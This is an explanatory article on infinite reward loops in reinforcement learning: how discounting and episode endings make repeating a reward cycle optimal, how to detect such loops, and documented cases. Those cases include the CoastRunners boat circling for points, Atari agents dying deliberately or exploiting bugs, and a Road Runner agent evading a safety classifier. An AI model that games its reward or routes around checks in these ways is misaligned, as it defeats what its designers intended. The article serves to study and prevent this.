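# Infinite reward loops in reinforcement learning

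## Rewards, returns and episodes

A boat-racing program that learns only from its score can end up circling one patch of water and never finishing the race. It earns more points by knocking over the same targets each time they reappear than it would by finishing.

The boat comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), and its circuit is an example of a reward loop, a cycle of states and actions that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain in reward. Older papers use the terms "positive reward cycle" or "positive circuit". If nothing in the task ends the cycle or reduces its reward, the agent can repeat it forever, which is why it is called an "infinite reward loop". Whether repeating the cycle is the agent's best option depends on how it adds up rewards over time and on what, if anything, ends the task.

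Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each time step the agent is in some state, a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what can happen next. In the boat game, the state includes the boat's position and speed and which targets are standing. The agent picks an action, such as steering left, then enters a new state and receives a number, the reward, which can be negative. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is called its policy, and it may involve chance. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward. The definition of a state matters for loops, because a boat that returns to the same spot at the same speed is back in the same state only once the targets have reappeared.

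What the agent maximises is the return, which is the sum of all the rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it and so on, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Take γ = 0.9 and a reward of 10. If the reward comes on the next step it counts as 10, one step later as 9, one step after that as 8.1, and from the twenty-third step onwards it counts for less than 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and at γ = 1 delay costs nothing. Since chance usually plays some part in what happens, the agent maximises the expected return, i.e. the average over the ways things could turn out.

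Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the expected return in another form that makes it easier to see why a policy might loop. They multiply the reward for each state-action pair by the discounted number of times the policy visits that pair, then add up the results. Apart from the discount for delay, the tenth visit to a pair adds as much to the return as the first, so a policy can raise its return by revisiting rewarded pairs as well as by finding pairs with higher rewards.

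### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

An episode is one run of a task, from a starting state until the task ends or something cuts the run off. The difference between these two ways of stopping is important. A game of chess or a trip through a maze ends on its own, but keeping a chemical plant at the right temperature has no natural end.

Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, a paper on an open-source library of reinforcement learning tasks, call the two kinds of ending termination and truncation. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a certain state, typically success or failure, after which no reward can follow. It is truncated when time runs out, even though it could have continued. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two. Their example is a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line terminates the episode, the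 agent can cross it in a way that would lead to a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the end of the last lap is a truncation, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race were continuing, which is slower over those laps but safer.

One task can have both kinds of ending. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds on boards of at most ten by ten cells. In several of them, the agent gets 50 for entering a goal cell, which ends the episode, and by default it loses 1 on every step. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The task itself has no discounting, so an agent that reaches the goal in ten steps has a return of 40, and one that wanders until the cutoff has a return of −100.

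To choose well, the agent needs some idea of how good each state is. The value of a state is the return that the agent expects from that state onwards if it follows its policy. One way to estimate it is to play many episodes to the end and average the returns that followed each visit, but this is slow when episodes are long and impossible when they never end. Most practical methods use bootstrapping instead, which means estimating a state's value from the next reward plus the current estimate of the next state's value. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. The one-step update target is

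y = r + γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the current estimate for s′, and the learner shifts its estimate V(s) some of the way towards y. At a termination the target is just r. At a truncation the second term stays in if the time limit is only a training convenience, a rule that Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, spell out.

A one-state loop shows how bootstrapping handles repeated reward. The state's only action gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. Suppose the value estimate starts at 0 and is replaced with its target at each update. With γ = 0.9, the estimate goes to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and approaches 10, where the target equals the estimate because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With γ = 1, it goes to 1, 2, 3, 4 and keeps growing. States that lead into the loop also gain value because their targets include the loop's estimate, so an agent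 can learn to head for the loop from a distance.

### What "unbounded" means

An infinite reward loop is infinite in the sense that an agent could stay in it forever. The agent's return may be finite or infinite, depending on how it adds up its rewards.

Without discounting, the return from a reward loop in a task that never ends can grow without limit, meaning that the sum of rewards is finite at every step but eventually exceeds any given number. This makes policies hard to compare. A loop that gives a reward of 1 per round and a loop that gives 100 per round both have an infinite return, so the return alone gives no reason to prefer the second. A fixed time limit removes this problem, because the return from an episode of T steps is at most T times the largest reward. Pardo and colleagues therefore allow γ = 1 when the maximum episode length is fixed, though they note that in practice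 people often keep γ below 1 to give short-term rewards more weight.

With γ below 1 the return has a ceiling, even if the agent goes round forever. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). So if the largest reward available on any step is R, the return cannot exceed

R / (1 − γ)

The discounted return can be at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest reward, which is ten times at γ = 0.9, a hundred times at 0.99 and a thousand times at 0.999. This bound keeps the return finite, but looping is still the best policy if everything else the agent could do returns less.

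Some methods for tasks without an end drop the sum altogether and maximise the average reward per step, taken over a longer and longer run:

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n, as n grows without limit

This average cannot exceed the largest single reward, so it is always finite. The only thing that matters about a loop is its reward per step. A ring of three states that gives a reward of 1 on one of its three steps has an average of 1/3. A loop that gives 6 every three steps is better than a loop that gives 10 every ten steps, because it averages 2 per step instead of 1. As n grows, the time the agent took to reach the loop stops affecting the average. So does any reward, however large, that the agent can collect only once, because that reward divided by n approaches zero.

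### Stand-ins and intended performance

Designers can end up rewarding an agent for going in circles because, according to OpenAI, it is difficult and sometimes impossible to capture exactly what one wants. They therefore use "imperfect but easily measured proxies". In the boat game, the proxy was the score. The game gave points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

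Designers also have a practical reason to add rewards along the way, even when they can measure the real goal. An agent that starts out steering at random may never reach the finish line. If that is the only place it can get a reward, every attempt may get none, and the agent then cannot tell which of its moves were better. Adding intermediate rewards is called reward shaping. It is a common source of loops because a reward for a step towards the goal also rewards repeating that step, unless something rules that out.

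Designers can also have a program learn the reward from human judgements, but a learned reward is also a stand-in for the true one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a gridworld in which an agent waters tomatoes. The true reward is given when the agent waters a tomato, which happens on its first visit to that cell. The reward was learned only from comparisons between pairs of runs. After 1,800 comparisons, there had been many pairs in which one run visited more tomato cells, and that run was always preferred. The resulting reward was given every time the agent entered a tomato cell. The best policy under the true reward visits all the tomatoes, but the learned reward led to a policy that looped in a single tomato cell. This can happen even if every comparison is correct, because a preference for more tomato cells fits both rewards as long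 as no run shows the agent returning to the same cell for more reward.

We need a second measure besides the reward to say that a looping agent has gone wrong. Leike and colleagues give their test worlds a "performance function", hidden from the agent, which scores its intended performance, meaning how well it does what the designers actually want. They call a problem a robustness problem when this function matches the reward and a specification problem when it differs. Outside a test world, nobody has the function written down, and the only standard is what the designer would want the agent to do.

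A loop is a fault only by this second measure. In a standard exercise, the agent moves a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright, and receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole has not fallen. A good agent keeps returning to much the same positions and collecting the reward, ideally forever. This is roughly a reward loop, and it is what the designer asked for. You cannot tell it apart from the boat's circling by the rewards alone.

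Skalse and colleagues turn the same point into a definition. They call a pair of reward functions, a proxy and the true reward, "hackable" if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way, as the boat's score does with circling and finishing. They also prove that if one allows every policy, including those that choose at random, a pair is unhackable only when the two rewards rank all policies identically or when one of them ranks all policies as equal. For any other pair, a reversal exists somewhere among the policies, but training may never come across it. The result also depends on allowing every policy. In their example of a robot that cleans a three-room house, with each room worth the same to the owner, a reward for just two of the rooms never reverses the true ranking of any two cleaning plans, while a reward for the attic alone does.

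*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. A boat that circled twice for extra points but still raced better than the base policy would not count as hacking, even though the proxy ranks those detours wrongly. This test seems more useful for judging a trained agent, since it measures how much harm the loop did. The stricter definition is better suited to checking, before any training, whether a reward leaves room for a harmful loop at all.

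Reward loops are a form of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples, and most of the causes they discuss can produce such behaviour without the agent repeating anything. One agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the red block over. Other agents exploited bugs in a simulator or fooled the human who was judging them. Loops do not all have the same cause, since Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's behaviour to badly designed reward shaping, while the tomato agent would fit under learned rewards. Loops are distinct from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process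 that produces the reward, e.g. a sensor or the memory that stores the signal; the boat did not alter the scoring. Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in the specification of the task and not in the learning algorithm, and for someone who only wants to test whether an algorithm can maximise a score, the circling boat is a success. A better algorithm does not fix the problem and can make it appear, because it may find an intricate way to collect reward that a poorer one would have missed.

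## When repeating pays more than finishing

A designer can often work out before training whether repeating a loop will yield more reward than finishing. Suppose the agent is at the start of a loop. Each round takes k steps and gives a reward r on the last step. The finish is d steps away, and reaching it gives a reward R and ends the episode. There are no other rewards.

The first r arrives on step k and counts as γ^(k−1)r. Each later one arrives k steps after the one before and counts γ^k times as much. Adding up the series gives the value of looping forever:

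L = rγ^(k−1) / (1 − γ^k)

Going straight to the finish is worth

F = γ^(d−1)R

Mixed plans, such as looping three times and then finishing, need no separate check. An agent that loops once and then finishes gets rγ^(k−1) + γ^k F. This is more than F exactly when rγ^(k−1) > (1 − γ^k)F, or, dividing both sides by 1 − γ^k, when L > F. After one round the agent is back in the same state with the same choice, so if looping was better than finishing the first time, it still is, and the best policy never finishes. The argument holds only if every round is alike, so it fails if the reward shrinks with repetition or if a time limit leaves fewer steps after each round.

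Suppose an agent in a race earns a reward of 1 for each 10-step circuit and 100 for reaching the finish, which is 50 steps away. The last column of the table shows the finishing reward at which repeating the circuit and finishing the race yield the same return.

| γ | Looping forever | Finishing, R = 100 | Break-even R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 103.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 61.1 | 15.6 |
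| 0.999 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 104.6 |
| 0.9999 | 999.6 | 99.5 | 1,004.5 |

At γ = 0.99, finishing is better by a wide margin. At γ = 0.999, looping is better, so a more far-sighted agent keeps looping where a less far-sighted one would finish the race. The finish can never be worth more than 100 and is already worth 61 at γ = 0.99, so raising γ can add at most 39. The loop's value has no such limit and grows about tenfold each time 1 − γ shrinks tenfold.

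Without discounting, an agent that completes n rounds and then finishes gets a return of nr + R. Another round always increases the return, so no plan that finishes is optimal. Increasing R doesn't change this, but a penalty of more than 0.1 per step would, because the penalties in each round would then exceed its reward.

### The discount factor works in both directions

In the top row of the table, where γ = 0.9, looping again beats finishing, though narrowly, because a reward 50 steps away is discounted to almost nothing and the first round of the loop takes only 10 steps. In this race finishing is the best policy only for discount factors between about 0.901 and 0.99895. Below that range the agent discounts the finish reward too heavily, and above it the loop's future rewards are worth more than finishing.

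This helps explain why the literature contains opposite advice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) warns about high discount factors. It covers agents that learn by imitating an expert and receive a positive reward for each action that matches the expert's. An agent can follow the expert to the end of the task, or it can alternate between an expert action and a different one to stay in the task as long as possible. Suppose the expert's route takes 100 steps and each matching action gives a reward of 1. At γ = 0.99, the return is about 63 for following the expert and about 50 for alternating from the start. At γ = 0.999, the returns are about 95 and 500.

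*What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) gives a reason to set the discount factor lower. Tractography means tracing nerve fibres through a brain scan, and an agent can earn extra reward by circling in the white matter instead of reaching the grey matter, where the trace should end. Most of the discount factors the paper arrived at by tuning were between 0.5 and 0.85, while 0.9 to 0.99 is standard. The paper suggests that an agent loses some reward at first when it turns back, because its steps no longer line up with the fibres, and that a short-sighted agent will not take that loss for a later gain. This is one of several explanations in the paper, and it applies only where entering the loop loses the agent reward, which it does not in the race.

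*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) warns that discounting can itself make an endless loop optimal. In its example, a robot minimises its total cost on a line of positions from 0 to 5. A move from position x costs x + 1, and the goal is at 5. Walking there from 0 costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also push against the wall at 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, pushing forever has infinite cost, so the robot walks to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, pushing forever costs only 10 and walking costs 11.4, so the best policy never reaches the goal. At 0.95 the figures are 20 and 13.1, and the robot walks again. Raising the discount factor removes the loop in this example because the loop accumulates costs rather than rewards.

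So lowering the discount factor is safe only when the goal is close enough that its reward still matters after discounting. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) defines a useful measure called the "subjective discount", the smallest discount factor such that the target policy stays optimal at every value from there up to the task's own discount factor. For the choice at the start of the race, with γ = 0.99, it is about 0.901. The paper focuses on learning speed, since smaller discount factors make common algorithms converge faster. For loops, it would also help to know how far γ can rise before the policy changes, because people often raise it when they move to longer tasks.

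### What a finishing bonus has to outweigh

If finishing ends the episode, the agent gives up all the reward it could still have collected from the loop, so the finishing bonus must be large enough to make up for that loss. When γ is close to 1, the lost reward is roughly the loop's average reward per step, r/k, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). In the race at γ = 0.999, this is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, close to the exact break-even figure of 104.6. If the designer then raises γ from 0.999 to 0.9999, the bonus must be about ten times as large.

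A smaller finishing bonus is enough if the agent can keep earning reward after it finishes. Georgiev and colleagues also study a robot that jumps back to the start each time it reaches the goal and minimises its average cost per step. The bonus then only has to make repeated trips to the goal better, per step, than the best cycle that avoids it. In the race, with an instant restart, the loop earns 0.1 per step, or 5 in the 50 steps it takes to finish, so any bonus above 5 is enough. Georgiev and colleagues show that a bonus can also be too large in this setting, because it may favour a shorter but higher-cost route that brings the robot back to the bonus sooner.

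Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had already found much the same difference with human trainers. In their main experiments, people taught a simulated robot to navigate a 30-state grid, with the goal 19 steps from the start, by pressing one key for +1 and another for −1. People tend to reward more than they punish, so a robot could often collect a net gain by going in circles. When reaching the goal ended the episode, performance was best at low discount factors and fell sharply as γ approached 1. In this version, 86.6% of the trainers had created at least one "positive circuit", a loop with a net positive reward. In a second version, reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start and the task continued. Performance was then generally high at every discount factor below 1 that they tried.

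The experiment suggests that the ending, together with generous rewards, caused much of the problem. However, the restart changes what the agent maximises, and a designer may have good reasons to want an ending.

### Optimal loops and loops that learning gets stuck in

An agent may also loop when finishing would earn more reward. In the race at γ = 0.99, the finish is worth six times as much as the loop, but an agent that starts with random moves will almost certainly find the loop first. It has no estimate of the finish's value because it has never been there. Once bootstrapping has spread the loop's value, the agent's preferred action leads back to the loop from most places. If it tries a random action on one step in ten, and all 50 steps to the finish go against its current preference, its chance of taking them in a row is at most 1 in 10^50.

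Georgiev and colleagues trained agents on a grid maze and varied only how often the agents explored at random. Moves went astray about once in a thousand steps. With no random exploration, the longest route any trained agent took to the goal was 27,731 steps. With exploration on a quarter of the steps or more, the longest was 67. The shortest route in every condition was 64. The penalties were the same throughout, so the wandering agent had failed to learn and was not exploiting anything.

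Knox and Stone separated the two causes more deliberately. Their main algorithm swept through every state of the maze about 40 times per time step, so the agent acted almost optimally for whatever rewards its trainer had given, and any circling was behaviour the rewards favoured. They then tried algorithms that mostly update states near the agent's current position, as many practical methods do. Performance fell even in the version with restarts, where the full sweeps had worked well. They attributed this to the positive human rewards, which seem to keep an agent near places it already knows.

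The remedy for a looping agent depends on whether the loop is optimal. If finishing would give a higher return, more exploration or starting some episodes close to the finish can help the agent escape the loop. If the loop is optimal, these measures only help the agent find it, and an agent that used to finish may stop doing so once it discovers the loop. The designer can tell which case applies by comparing the return from looping, L, with the return from finishing, F, at the discount factor used in training.

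### Checking a reward function before training

The designer can start by listing every reward the agent can collect more than once in an episode, noting what the agent must do to collect it again, how many steps that takes, and what it loses along the way. A reward of 5 for picking up a box is harmless if the box stays picked up, but it creates a loop with k = 2 if the agent can drop the box without penalty and pick it up again.

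Lists like this miss loops that combine several rewards. An exact method for small models of the task treats each state as a node and each action as an arrow to the next state, labelled with its reward. It then finds the maximum cycle mean, which is the largest average reward per step over any cycle of arrows. Karp (1978) gave a formula and a fast algorithm for the minimum cycle mean, and reversing the sign of every reward and of the result gives the maximum.

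Pick a starting state s, and let Dⱼ(v) be the largest total reward of any walk of exactly j steps from s to v. Righini, in *The minimum mean cycle problem*, a set of lecture slides, builds the equivalent table for costs one step at a time: the best walk of j steps to v is a best walk of j − 1 steps to some state u, plus the arrow from u to v. With n states, the table runs from j = 0 to j = n, and the answer is

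λ = max over v of [ min over j < n of (Dₙ(v) − Dⱼ(v)) / (n − j) ]

Suppose a robot is meant to cycle through three states, from A to B to C and back to A, with rewards of 1, 0 and 6 for the three transitions. Another transition goes straight from B to A and gives a reward of 4. Starting from A, the highest total rewards are as follows, with a dash where no walk of that length exists.

| Steps | A | B | C |
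|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 5 | – | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | – |

For A the fractions are (7 − 0)/3 = 2.33 and (7 − 5)/1 = 2, and the smaller is 2. For B the only fraction is (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5. No walk of three steps ends at C, so we can ignore C. The maximum is 2.5, which is the average reward per step for moving back and forth between A and B. The intended round averages 7/3, or 2.33, even though it contains the largest single reward.

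In Karp's proof, subtracting a constant from every arrow's reward lowers both the true answer and the formula's value by that constant, so one can assume that the best cycle averages exactly 0. Going round a cycle then never improves a walk, so the best walk to any state needs fewer than n steps. A walk of n steps can at most equal it, which keeps the formula's value at or below 0. The value reaches 0 at some state because a walk can go round the best cycle any number of times without changing its total.

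A task contains a cycle with a net gain exactly when λ is above 0. If the finish ends the episode, no cycle passes through it, so when λ is positive and rewards are not discounted, no finishing bonus is large enough to outweigh repeating the cycle. With γ just below 1, the bonus has to be about λ/(1 − γ). If the task restarts at the finish, the designer adds an arrow from the finish to the start and checks whether the best cycle uses it.

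The work grows with the number of states times the number of arrows. A grid of 100 cells with four moves from each takes about 40,000 steps. Adding ten targets, each either standing or knocked down, multiplies the number of states by 1,024 and the work by about a million. For larger tasks, a designer has to simplify the model, and the method will miss any loop that depends on a detail the model leaves out. The method also assumes that each action has only one possible result.

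One can always check a reward function by comparing two runs by hand. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend taking a run that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and computing the return of both. If the run with the unwanted behaviour has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. When checking for reward loops, it makes sense to use the same discount factor and episode length as in training, because the comparison for the race above gives opposite results at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999.

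### How published and expert-made rewards fare

Knox and colleagues propose eight "sanity checks" for reward functions, one of which is to compare the function's ranking of runs with people's. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined 10 of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of a run in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and of another in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions ranked the crash higher. They also estimated the crash rate below which each reward function would give driving a higher return than staying parked. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, although one of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

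These are not reward loops, but they also arose because nobody had added up the rewards over a whole run. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that circles to collect reward for progress as a common loophole in reinforcement learning. They found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suspect that the designers had removed such behaviour by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to them had tuned their rewards this way. But a reward tuned until one algorithm stops looping may produce loops again with longer training or a better algorithm. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length, and without these, outsiders can't work out whether looping earns more reward than finishing.

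In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to design a reward function and choose a learning algorithm and its settings. The task was a gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and on each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

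To test a reward function, Booth and colleagues computed its best policy directly and checked whether that policy kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the true goal did. Because the agent didn't have to learn the policy, any failure was due to the reward function. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants' reward functions passed, but only 47% passed when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 53% therefore did not encode the task in every layout.

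One participant assigned a reward of −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though they rank the situations sensibly. On a small grid with food and water nine steps apart, staying at the water earns 0.3 per step. A trip to the food and back earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps out, 1 on each of the roughly ten steps before thirst returns, and −1 on each of the nine steps back. That comes to about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way out.

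Most participants (83%) reasoned this way, ranking how good each situation is, and only 30% mentioned reward adding up over time. One participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet their own reward function gave a reward of 0.5 for that state. With food and water in opposite corners, the best policy under that function was to stay at the water. Nearly all participants (97%) added intermediate rewards, although every available algorithm could learn the task from the true goal alone.

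Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 reward functions for this task at discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5. A function's performance at one discount factor barely predicted its performance at another, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means an identical order. Loops may not be the main reason, because the study measured performance during learning rather than the best policies, and it used a single small task. Still, a reward function found by trial and error at one discount factor needs checking again at another.

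### Signs during training

When an agent discovers an optimal loop, its return goes up while its success rate falls or stays near zero, and its episodes run to their step limit instead of ending early. Researchers can see this only if they record success and reward separately. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight driving papers with intermediate rewards, only three of which reported the return. Readers of most of the eight therefore could not tell to what extent frequent collisions came from poor learning rather than from the reward itself.

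Long episodes alone are weak evidence of a reward loop, because in tasks like balancing a pole a long episode is the goal. It helps to compare the agent's return with that of a scripted run that completes the task. If the agent earns a higher return without finishing, the reward is at fault. If its return levels off well below that of the scripted run, the agent is more likely stuck. Both returns should use the training discount factor, since training logs often show the undiscounted sum.

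Some recent systems that use language models to write reward functions collect these signals automatically. *RF-Agent* (2026) tracks each component of the reward during training, along with success rates and episode lengths, and passes the record to the model that writes the next version. If one component keeps climbing while success stays flat, it is probably the one the agent is farming. *RDA* (2026) uses a model that can interpret images to examine the agent's behaviour, on the grounds that earlier automated methods could not detect when the agent departed from the instructions. On simulated robot tasks, its rewards matched or beat human-written ones for success and followed the instructions more closely. Each candidate reward still needs a full training run, which wastes computation if comparing two returns beforehand would have shown the fault.

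## Recorded loops in games and simulators

Most documented reward loops come from video games, and most of those date from 2016 to 2018. Games are convenient for testing agents because researchers can use the score as the reward instead of designing one. But they did not write the scoring rules and may not know all of them. Many of the games were made for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, and researchers run them on an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware.

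### Targets that come back

In December 2016 OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing each circle to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored higher than a boat can by completing the course in the normal way. Its score was on average 20 percent above that of human players.

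This last detail suggests that looping earned more reward than finishing, and that the agent was not merely stuck. The game does not reward progress directly, so a boat that finishes earns little beyond the points for targets along the way, and it loses the chance to hit more. OpenAI's post does not give the discount factor or the length of a run, so outsiders cannot redo the comparison.

Later accounts differ slightly from OpenAI's, in which the score was the only reward. The researchers used the score unchanged, and without the points for targets, the agent would have had little to learn from. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks, which can make it sound as if researchers had added a bonus to an existing reward for finishing.

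OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or training it on many similar games so that it could infer what a race is for. They also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They reported no results for these proposals. The tomato-watering agent looped even though its reward came from feedback, so feedback does not guarantee that an agent will avoid loops.

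Agents have also fallen into reward loops in games other than CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), the announcement of a library of over 1,000 games, mentions "numerous examples" of agents that farm rewards instead of completing the game's mission. The reward was the increase in the game's score. In two clips, characters in Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance move in endless loops because this earns points quickly. The announcement gives no scores or counts, so it offers little evidence of how common such games are.

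Some loops that exploit reappearing targets end on their own. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents for eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method that uses only the total score of each episode. In each round, it makes 798 randomly altered copies of the agent's neural network, plays one episode with each, and starts the next round from an average of the 50 highest-scoring networks, giving more weight to the best. In Alien, one agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where enemies appear, to collect points for each new arrival. This loop was bound to end because the item's effect wears off and the agent could not tell when.

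Chrabaszcz and colleagues connect this behaviour with their decision not to clip rewards, i.e. not to cut large rewards down to a fixed maximum. Without clipping, an agent focuses more on whatever scores highest, sometimes neglecting the game's main objective. Clipping would have made a few large rewards less attractive, but it would not prevent a loop like the boat's if the reward for every target were already below the maximum.

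### Losing a life to earn more

In many games, a loop can continue after the agent fails, because the agent loses one of several lives and resumes play from an earlier point, which may be a good place to earn points.

In the game Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used the game's score, scaled down, as the reward. Their paper, *Trial without Error*, describes a "Score Exploit" that earlier researchers had already seen. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2, because Level 2 takes a long time to master.

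The agent loses a life on each repeat, so this loop ends when the lives run out. Unlike with the boat's circle, learning also gets stuck in this loop. Saunders and colleagues call it a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score although a very different policy would do better. They add that a human player would never get stuck there.

Their paper was about preventing disasters during training, and the experiment counted any death on Level 1 as a disaster. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and replaced any action about to kill it. A classifier then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. An early version worked at first, but after 16 million frames the agent was dying almost as often as one with no supervision. The classifier still blocked the usual exploit, but the agent had found another, which was to move along the very top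 of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. That position presumably looked unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000, compared with one in 200 for an agent with no supervision.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising deaths without blocking them after human supervision ended. They made the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so dying for points could never produce a net gain. The agent still died occasionally, and the rate did not seem to be falling towards zero. When they investigated similar lapses in Pong, they found that the agent kept forgetting how bad the forbidden move was and had to make it again to relearn this. So a penalty that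 outweighs the reward from a loop may not keep a learning agent out of it entirely.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a cycle in Q\*bert in which an agent loses a life and earns it back. In this game, the player jumps between platforms to complete a level while enemies give chase. After collecting some points, their agent stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died too, and the points for killing it were enough to earn an extra life, which replaced the one the agent had just lost. The agent repeated this over and over.

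This cycle can arise without a bug, because enemies follow the player, killing one earns points, and enough points earn a life. None of these rules would cause the cycle alone. Running out of lives would normally end the game, but here the agent could keep replacing the ones it lost. Ending each episode at the first death would have stopped the cycle before the second round, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. Only their limit of 25,000 steps per episode was certain to end the cycle.

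An agent can also use death as a shortcut without entering a loop. In *First return, then explore* (2020), an agent played Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about searching rooms for keys and treasure. Losing a life carried no penalty, so the agent learned to die on purpose to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. It often reached the treasure room with no lives left, and a bug in the Atari software kept it from going on to the next level. The researchers then ended each episode at the first death.

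### Faults in the program

A second Q\*bert agent did rely on a bug. It completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level, and the platforms started to blink. The score rose rapidly to nearly 1 million by the 25,000-step limit, an average of about 40 points per step. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved this way.

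The agent could not trigger the bug reliably. The same network played 30 runs that began with different numbers of idle moves, and 22 ended with a low score. The study's best Q\*bert agent averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is about what one would expect if the other eight runs had each scored nearly 1 million.

Evolution strategies use neither discounting nor bootstrapping, so an agent can end up in a reward loop without estimating values, simply through selection for total score.

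The agent that found the reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge was not looping, although the key is often mentioned alongside these cases. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used the game's score as the reward and started their agent near the end of a recorded human game. Whenever at least a fifth of its attempts matched the human's score from that point on, they moved the starting point further back, until the agent could play from the beginning. The human scored 71,500 in about 15 minutes, and the agent reached 74,500 in about 12. Salimans and Chen attribute the extra points to diamonds the agent picked up along the way. The agent also used a key that reappeared to take a different route from the human's, but they do not describe it collecting the key repeatedly.

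The researchers gave two different explanations for the key's return. OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), the notes that came with their code, attributes it to an emulator flaw that the agent had learned to exploit. In the later paper, Salimans and Chen say that the key comes back after enough time has passed, a feature of the game they had not known about.

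Other agents have scored far more in the same game. In *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018), some test runs exploited a previously unreported bug and scored above 100,000, and as high as 804,900. Scores this large suggest that the agent was collecting some reward repeatedly. The researchers left these runs out of their average.

### Keeping the ball in play

Some agents prolong an activity even when it offers no score. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 games and simulations with curiosity as the only reward. A second model learns to predict what will happen next, and the agent's reward is the size of that model's error. The agent therefore earns less from a situation as the model gets better at predicting it.

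In one experiment, a single agent controlled both paddles in Pong, a simple table tennis game. Its rallies eventually grew so long that the emulator broke down, cycling through background colours and no longer responding to the agent's actions.

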